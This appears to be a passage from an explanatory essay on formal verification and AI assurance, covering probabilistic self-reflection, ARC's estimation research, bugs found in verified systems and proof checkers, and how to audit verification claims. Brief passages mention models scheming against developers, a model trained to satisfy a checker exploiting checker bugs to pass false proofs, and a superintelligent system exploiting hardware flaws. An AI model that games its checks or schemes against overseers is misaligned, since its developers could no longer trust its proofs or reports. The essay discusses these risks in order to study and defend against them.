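An agent that used such reasoning on its own code would also need probabilities for mathematical statements. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Klein, described a verifier that runs out of time before it settles whether a system has some property, and reports an answer with 80 per cent confidence. Mathematicians do something similar when they believe, without proof, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

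Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of confidence, because it requires probability 1 for everything that follows from the axioms, including consequences nobody has worked out. For example, the trillionth digit of π is fixed by the definition of π, but someone who has not calculated it can sensibly give each possible value a probability of one in ten.

Statements about the agent's own probabilities are harder still. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no consistent formal system strong enough to express basic arithmetic can define truth for its own statements. If it could, it would contain a version of "this statement is false", which is true exactly if it is false. Probability has a similar problem. Let W be the statement "the agent gives W a probability below 30 per cent". If the agent knows that it gives W 20 per cent, it can conclude that W is true and should give it 100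 per cent, but if it knows that it gives W 40 per cent, it can conclude that W is false and should give it zero.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The agent may know its own probabilities as precisely as anyone likes, but not exactly. Write P(φ) for the probability that it gives to a statement φ. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states two rules, for any numbers a and b:

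```
if a < P(φ) < b,             then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1
if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0,    then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b
```

The first rule makes the agent certain of any range that strictly contains its true probability, and the second makes it give no credence to a range that excludes it. The solution for W is P(W) = 0.3. The agent is then certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001 but uncertain which side of 0.3 it falls on, and it assigns a 30 per cent probability to P(W) being just below 0.3. This matches the probability of W, so the contradiction disappears. Programmers accept a similar limit when they avoid testing whether two floating-point numbers are exactly equal.

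This matters for successors because Löb's theorem concerns an agent that wants complete certainty about its own reasoning. If near-certainty is possible without contradiction, an agent might be able to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky cautioned that nobody had yet shown this. The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to calculate them.

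Readers of Yudkowsky's post also found that the rules are too weak to guarantee good decisions. One of them described an agent that can take 5 points for certain, or choose an option that gives 10 points unless a statement G is true. G resembles W and has a probability of 0.1, so the second option gives 9 points on average. But the rules allow the agent to believe that G would probably be true if it took that option. An agent that believes this takes the 5 points and never tries the other option, so nothing contradicts its belief.

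Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that a computer can run, at least in principle. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. The algorithm works like a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the price of the share is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if shares in "this digit is 7" stayed away from ten cents for distant digits of π, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly betting against those prices.

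The guarantee concerns the long run and does not establish how accurate the probability of a particular statement is after a given amount of computing. The algorithm shows that sensible probabilities for unproved statements are possible, but it is far too slow for practical use, such as helping an agent decide whether to install a successor.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It wants to replace the proof with an estimate that people can revise, because noise makes it hard to prove things about trained networks. A proof has to allow for the largest sum that many small irregularities could produce, whereas a heuristic estimator would give the typical sum.

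ARC defines a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. By default, it treats quantities as independent. Suppose a network does something disastrous only when two internal signals are on at once, and each is on for one input in 1,000. The estimator multiplies the two probabilities and gets one in a million. If someone then shows that the same rare word turns both signals on, the estimate rises to about one in 1,000. A valid proof would never need such a correction, but it might be impossible to find.

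Because estimates can be corrected, it is hard to define when an estimator is good. ARC wanted the estimator's errors to be unpredictable, so that nobody could improve its estimates without a new argument, and tried to express this as a form of accuracy. According to ARC's *Research update*, this ran into obstacles even for small and simple sets of arguments, so the researchers dropped that definition and left the question open.

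In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. Sampling is a natural baseline because anyone can run a network on random inputs and count the results. But 10,000 runs will probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that in early experiments, methods that use the network's internals beat simple sampling. ARC now conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

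*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports ARC's clearest success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of successive layers, and a wide one has many units in each layer. ARC's method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. Suppose a unit receives a number z that follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit outputs max(z, 0), and a formula gives that output's mean as 0.399 and its variance as 0.341. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to estimate the mean with a typical error of 0.001. The next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many roughly independent numbers closely follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue. ARC also tracks some of the ways the distribution departs from a bell curve.

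These estimates were significantly more accurate than those from random sampling on wide networks. ARC also estimated low probabilities, and has since developed fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products. Several estimation problems can be written in this form.

The main result covers networks with random weights, but the weights that matter for safety come from training. Training creates the kind of dependence that the method must either detect or assume is absent. Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to small errors. If an output follows a bell curve and the estimator understates its standard deviation by 10 per cent, an event estimated at one in a million really happens about nine times in a million.

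In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its agenda an ambitious bet and plans to use explanations of networks to detect misalignment. A serious objection in the discussion around *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation cannot cover everything in a large network, so it has to leave things out. Scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training. The method would still need to explain scheming while ignoring countless other details that also contribute nothing. A researcher who has returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, but that critics might not find them more comforting.

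### Where the numbers come from

A probabilistic formal system gives accurate results only if the probabilities put into it are accurate. Some can be based on measurements, such as the rate of random hardware faults, because operators of large data centres have counted faulty chips. Tests on an agent can also supply the entries of a Markov model, but this is slow when the events are rare. Suppose the company finds 300 cases in which the invoice agent's notes were wrong, and the agent paid a thief in three of them. That suggests a probability of 0.01, the value in the table. But if the true value were 0.02, the company would still see three or fewer such payments about 15 per cent of the time, and the chance of paying a thief within 1,000 invoices would be 19 per cent, not 10.

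The chance that the specification or the world model is wrong usually can't be estimated by counting past failures. Nobody has a large collection of similar world models with a record of how many proved wrong. The 10 per cent in the table of assumptions is a judgement, and the total remains a judgement even when the other figure added to it is a measured 0.1 per cent. A company that reported "11.11 per cent" would be overstating the precision of its estimate.

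Rough judgements can still guide decisions. If the true figure for the world model were anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, the total would range from about 4 to 31 per cent, but the world model would remain the layer most in need of work. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which layer to work on than for certifying that a system is safe enough.

Some possibilities never receive a probability because nobody thought of them. The invoice model, for example, has no state in which the agent emails its notes to a stranger. Klein told MIRI that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people than with machines.

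### Opponents who do not fail at random

Probabilities that describe accidents can be useless against an intelligent opponent. Perhaps only one invoice in a billion would corrupt the agent's notes, but a thief who finds that invoice will send it every time. Voting does not help if the same invoice works on all three copies. The opponent may also be the AI system itself. In the worst case described in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, every aspect of a superintelligent system's execution may serve goals alien to ours, and the system might exploit flaws in its hardware.

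A model checker can allow for an opponent by leaving some steps without probabilities. PRISM then calculates the worst result over all the choices the opponent could make. Suppose that a thief in the invoice model can choose the documents, and that the best forgery makes the notes wrong 20 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. If nothing else changes, the chance of paying a thief within 1,000 invoices rises from 10 to 84 per cent. The 20 per cent is now the uncertain number, because it depends on how good the best possible forgery is. A guarantee needs an upper limit on that number, but testing gives only a lower limit, based on the best forgery the testers have found.

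Probability remains reliable against an opponent when the defender makes the random choice, and makes it last. A dishonest chip could defeat the earlier row and column checks on matrix products by deliberately adding 5 to two diagonally opposite entries and subtracting 5 from the other two. In a test from the 1970s by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the checker waits for the claimed product C of A and B, then picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares

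```
A · (B · r)   with   C · r
```

For this error, the two sides differ whenever the two digits of r differ, which happens half the time. Any other error also goes undetected with probability at most one half. Suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong. Changing digit j of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, in that entry's row, by the size of the error, so the difference cannot be zero for both values of the digit. After 40 tries with fresh random digits, the probability that a wrong product goes undetected is less than one in a trillion.

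This figure holds however intelligent the opponent is, as long as the arithmetic is exact and the opponent can neither predict r nor interfere with the comparison. The figure depends on an equation that C has to satisfy. Nobody has such an equation for harmless advice, so random tests of a chatbot give a probability only for the prompts the testers draw, and an attacker can choose different ones.

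## How verified systems have failed, and how to audit a claim

To judge how likely a proof's assumptions are to be false, one can start with cases in which they were. People have tested, attacked or closely read a number of systems with correctness proofs, and they have usually found faults. Most were in unverified code, the specification or the tools, so these are the places to check when a company says its software is verified.

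### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers and has to keep their data consistent when machines crash or the network loses messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and found 16 bugs:

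| Where the bug was | Number | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 10 | A server mistook part of a message for the whole message and crashed | Unverified code at the boundary |
| Program generated from proved code | 1 | A server ran out of stack memory | Modelling gap |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program was always true | Specification gap |
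| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program | Trusted base |

Verdi separated commands with newlines and spaces but didn't stop a user's data from containing them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server carried out both and sent two replies. Because the client expected only one, it matched later replies to the wrong requests. The proof that the servers agree on a series of commands was still valid, but they were agreeing on a command that no user had meant to send.

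The stack overflow was in a function that lists the requests a slow server has missed. The function calls itself once for each request, and every call uses memory until the list is complete. A proof assistant treats memory as unlimited, but the real program crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Verdi's theorem only rules out wrong answers, so the crash did not contradict it.

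The main problem with IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Applications generally expect this, and IronFleet's code did it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, so users could not safely infer this property from the word "verified". IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the property.

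Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules servers follow to reach agreement. They found none in the verified systems, although mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, also had no bugs in its connecting code. Three prototypes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern also appears in compilers.

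### Compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If a valid program gives different answers when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

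Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, the verified C compiler. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found bugs in its unproved front end, which reads the source code, but none in its proved optimisation passes. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their remark that CompCert lacked the "middle-end" bugs they had found in all the other compilers. The middle end rearranges a program to make it faster.

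*SoK* (2024), a survey of security guarantees, describes two faults that researchers later found in the proved parts of CompCert. One was in an analysis whose specification was too weak, and the other was in a helper function whose proof used a false axiom. The survey also notes that the Spectre attack violated a proved property of the seL4 kernel about how information may flow between programs. The proof did not rule out the attack because its model omitted the processor behaviour that Spectre exploits.

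### "Provably secure" encryption

Cryptographers have used the phrase "provably secure" for decades. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in 2013, collects cases in which the phrase misled people. In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption system and proved that anyone who could break it efficiently could also factor a large number into primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so even with this proof, the system's security depends on an assumption.

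Rabin's system encrypts a message m as the remainder when m² is divided by n, so decrypting means finding a square root. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can get its owner to decrypt chosen messages. Take n = 77. The attacker picks 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares with that remainder:

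```
10² = 100  = 77·1  + 23
32² = 1024 = 77·13 + 23
45² = 2025 = 77·26 + 23
67² = 4489 = 77·58 + 23
```

If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is a factor of n. The answer 32 also works, so each attempt succeeds about half the time. The attack is consistent with Rabin's theorem and relies on the same reasoning, since the owner can decrypt and can therefore factor n for the attacker. The fault was a specification gap, because the formal requirement did not account for an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

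In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. This was also a specification gap, because the security requirement had left out those messages. Attacks that measure a computer's power use or radiation exploit a modelling gap.

In another case, the proof was wrong. The designers of the OMS signature scheme published a four-page security proof in 2007, and two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme. The proof's readers were part of its trusted base, and they had missed an error. A proof assistant is meant to catch this kind of error, but only if someone uses it to check the proof.

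### Errors in verified cryptographic libraries

libcrux is a library of cryptographic code from the company Cryspen, also called CE Labs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in formal specifications and proofs.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains several of the faults in unverified code. In November 2025, a user found that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. Some processors lack an instruction for one step of the calculation, and the replacement code for them passed the wrong values. hpke-rs numbered messages with a 32-bit counter but checked it against a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would have returned to zero and reused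 numbers that must never repeat. In a third case, proved code correctly reported that a message was malformed, but the unverified code around it crashed in response.

Two of the specification errors concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM stores some numbers approximately, in d bits each. To recover a number from the stored value y, a program multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the fraction, gives the right rounding. For d = 4 and y = 1:

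```
correct:        (3329 + 8)    / 16  →  208
specification:  (3329 + 1664) / 16  →  312
```

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the reverse calculation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) notes that the running code used the correct formula. A completed proof attempt should have exposed the mismatch between the correct code and the wrong specification, but the build settings made the proof assistant accept that part without checking it.

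The same settings hid a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The project's documentation listed the affected module as fully verified.

Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, sells cryptographic audits and was in an open dispute with Cryspen. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives Cryspen's side, saying that the company documents which parts it has proved, that it has to re-verify all the code before accepting any change, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied that none of the project's automated runs had ever switched on the setting for checking slow proofs. An outsider can settle a disagreement like this by reading the build files. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) independently records the crash and several other faults as real and fixed.

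### Errors in the proof checker

Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug" describes how another AI agent attacked the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archives, which had no proofs.

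The other fault it found was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, computing that sum in 64 bits. For the largest possible n, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far past the end of the reserved space. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* lists the fix. The error was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean up to that time.

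Lean's checker runs on this runtime and can have faults of its own. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes the fix for a bug that could make the checker accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, that exploited another such bug. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the same reference, warned that this bug could be exploited even with Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from authors they don't trust.

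The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* lists several more, including one in which a small shortcut made the checker unsound. The checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it sometimes returns "no" when they are. That is safe, because at worst it rejects a valid proof. But to save time, the checker also stored groups of expressions it had found equal. It could return "no" for a and c, then "yes" for a and b and for b and c, after which it would return "yes" for a and c. Other parts of the checker relied on consistent answers, and a carefully built input used the change to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam, who built Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, reported the bug after finding it with the company's internal models.

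The usual protection is a second, independently written checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of about 17 million lines, which nobody could read, and argues that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to be in another. The second checker, nanoda, rejected the proofs based on Selsam's bug. But another bug fixed in the same release let a false proof pass both checkers, and Kumar used a separate bug in nanoda to get his false proof past it too.

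Other tools have similar faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how an error in Lean's text handling was used to make a bogus proof appear checked. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in an automatic solver that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

People built these false Lean proofs deliberately, and an honest author is very unlikely to write one by accident. But a model trained to satisfy the checker might find the kind of bug that makes them possible, just as Tan's models found weak specifications. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the false Collatz proof, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Proofs from an untrusted author are therefore safe to rely on only if they pass an up-to-date checker, and preferably more than one.

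### How often the proved part failed

In these cases, people rarely found that a program violated a theorem that a machine had actually checked. This is partly true by definition, because such a violation means that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong, so people blame a specification, an axiom or a tool. Users care more about whether they encounter fewer serious faults, and limited evidence suggests that they do.

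The most useful figures come from HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Bhargavan, who helped write it, counts 245,000 lines of proved source code and 1,800 lines of unproved supporting C code. In nine years, its developers twice had to correct a specification and change the proved code to match. Users found bugs in the unproved C code more often than that. This is a developer's account of his own project, but it agrees with what Fonseca et al. and Yang et al. found in systems they had not built.

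Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the lean-zip result is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it may seem.

### Auditing a claim

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to run its model on software from a supplier, whose brochure says "our model's inference engine is formally verified". The company asks for the theorem and receives this:

```
for all weights w and all prompts x of at most 4,096 tokens:
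    each token score from engine(w, x) is within 0.01 of f_w(x)
```

An auditor should first identify what the theorem leaves out. This one covers the scores for one next token, but not the step that picks a token or the software that carries out payments. Scanned invoices may also exceed its limit of 4,096 tokens. Because each score can be off by up to 0.01, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 0.02, so the engine is certain to rank the right token first only if that token leads by more than 0.02. The auditor should also run one ordinary prompt that meets the theorem's conditions, to check that the theorem is not vacuous.

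The next task is to list the assumptions, including those that the theorem doesn't mention, along with the evidence for each:

| Assumption | Supplier's evidence |
|---|---|
| The formal model of the engine matches its source code | An automatic translator, which nobody has proved correct |
| The GPU library multiplies matrices accurately | The chip maker's tests |
| The compiler preserves the program's meaning | None |
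| No intermediate number is too large for its format | Measurements on 10,000 prompts |
| The chips compute correctly | Error counts from the data centre |

An auditor should check the translator that turns source code into a form a proof assistant can read. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the one Cryspen uses for Rust, which works in 35 stages, and reports that some of them distort the meaning of the original code. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption is false, so the auditor should spend the most time on the assumptions with the weakest evidence.

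The auditor then checks for added axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and here the list contains the three standard ones and one more:

```
matmul_accurate: for all matrices A and B,
    gpu_multiply(A, B) is within 0.0001 of A · B
```

This is false, because if the entries are large enough, the product overflows and the library returns infinity. A proof that relies on this axiom establishes nothing, so the supplier has to limit the axiom to matrices with small entries, prove that the engine only ever multiplies such matrices, and run the proof again.

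A clean list of axioms also doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid. A January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) describes a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that showed no suspicious axioms and passed two re-checking tools, though it did not pass Comparator. The auditor should rebuild everything from source on a clean machine, using the latest checker and at least one independent checker, and look for settings that skip proofs.

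Another quick test is to break the engine on purpose, for example by deleting an important line, and rerun the proofs, which should fail. If they pass, either the specification does not cover that line, as with IronFleet's duplicate check, or the computer is not checking the proofs, as with libcrux. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes such changes automatically.

Next, the auditor has to match what the supplier proved to what the company will run. The supplier should publish a cryptographic hash of the exact source code it proved, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. It should also publish the compiler version and settings, so that the auditor can build the program and compare its hash with that of the program on the servers. The settings have to match too, because a wrong one caused one of Anthropic's three faults. The auditor has to repeat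 the comparison for each type of chip, because the engine may use different code on each. The replacement code in libcrux, for example, failed only on certain processors.

This theorem covers all weights, so it holds whichever weights file the company loads. But if the engine rounds the weights to 8 bits while loading them, w in the theorem stands for the rounded weights, and the company may have tested the originals. A proof about a particular network, such as a robustness certificate, applies only to a file with the same hash as the one verified.

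Testing should then concentrate on the places where proved and unproved code meet. Fonseca and colleagues did this by running Verdi's connecting code without the proved part. They imitated what a real operating system may do, such as delivering a message twice, stopping halfway through writing to disk or reporting a false error. These tests found all the bugs in the connecting code. For the inference engine, the auditor could try:

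- empty prompts, and prompts of 4,096 and 4,097 tokens;
- a damaged file of weights;
- the same prompt in batches of different sizes;
- a server that runs out of memory halfway through an answer.

A slow, simple version of the network gives the right scores for comparison.

Finally, the auditor asks which changes would void the proof. These include a new compiler, graphics driver, chip or number format, and a longer prompt limit. A newly discovered bug in the checker also means running the proofs again, and anyone relying on Lean would have had to do so at least three times between late July and late August 2026. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change, so the auditor should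 ask the supplier about both practices.

After the repairs, the supplier could defend a claim like this: "For prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, this build on this chip gives scores within 0.01 of the network's formula, assuming that the translator, compiler, GPU library and chips work correctly." The claim is useful to the company, but it isn't evidence that the agent will recognise a forged invoice.

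### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

To decide whether to use the agent, the company needs an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that such a case should justify a limit on how often a system causes a particular harm, such as once in a million uses. For the most critical systems, the limit is typically less than one failure in a billion.

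Testing alone can't support limits like these. If a system fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion, a company would need about three billion realistic tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also need to understand how the system works and why it won't fail.

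Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can make a system dependable by avoiding faults, keeping faults from causing a failure, or limiting and repairing the damage from a failure. Proofs mostly help with avoiding faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently understand trained networks well enough to rely on avoiding faults in them, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend surrounding the network with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify in the ordinary way.

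A guard can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the company wants the agent to make a bad payment at most once in a million invoices. Testing the whole system would take about three million invoices without a failure. The company could instead show that the network proposes a bad payment at most once in 1,000 invoices, and that the guard misses at most one in 1,000 of those bad payments. Each claim takes only about 3,000 tests, although the combined confidence is somewhat lower. The guard must be tested on the kinds of bad payment that the network proposes, because it may miss the same forgeries that the network misses.

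The company's case might then include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The engine computes the network's formula | The audited proof, and counts of hardware errors | Whether the formula gives good answers |
| The guard blocks payments above the purchase order or to unknown accounts | A proof about the guard | Whether the orders and accounts on file are genuine |
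| The network rarely approves a forgery | Fresh labelled invoices, and attacks by hired testers | New kinds of forgery |
| The company has considered the main dangers | A review by people who know purchasing and fraud, repeated after each incident | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Staff notice bad payments and recover the money | Drills, and records of past recoveries | Losses that staff discover too late |

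Only the first two claims rest on proofs, and even those need other evidence. For the other claims, the company depends on statistics, expert judgement and experience, and it has to repeat its tests when suppliers or fraudsters change their methods.

Some guards also need AI. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to recognise other vehicles, so it can make some of the same mistakes as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and models in several layers, with simple, conventionally verified guards as the last layer.

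A system can also fail even when every part meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this often happens because engineers considered only the machine and its immediate surroundings. For instance, a thief may persuade an employee to add an account to the company's files, and the guard would then correctly allow a payment to it. The proofs about the engine and the guard would still hold. To find this weakness, someone has to study how the company approves new suppliers.

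The claim about recovering money works because a payment is usually reversible or small enough for the company to survive losing. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an assurance case cannot rely on recovery when the harm would be irreversible or too large for society to accept. The same methods can still give early warning of such harms by recording near misses while there is time to stop.
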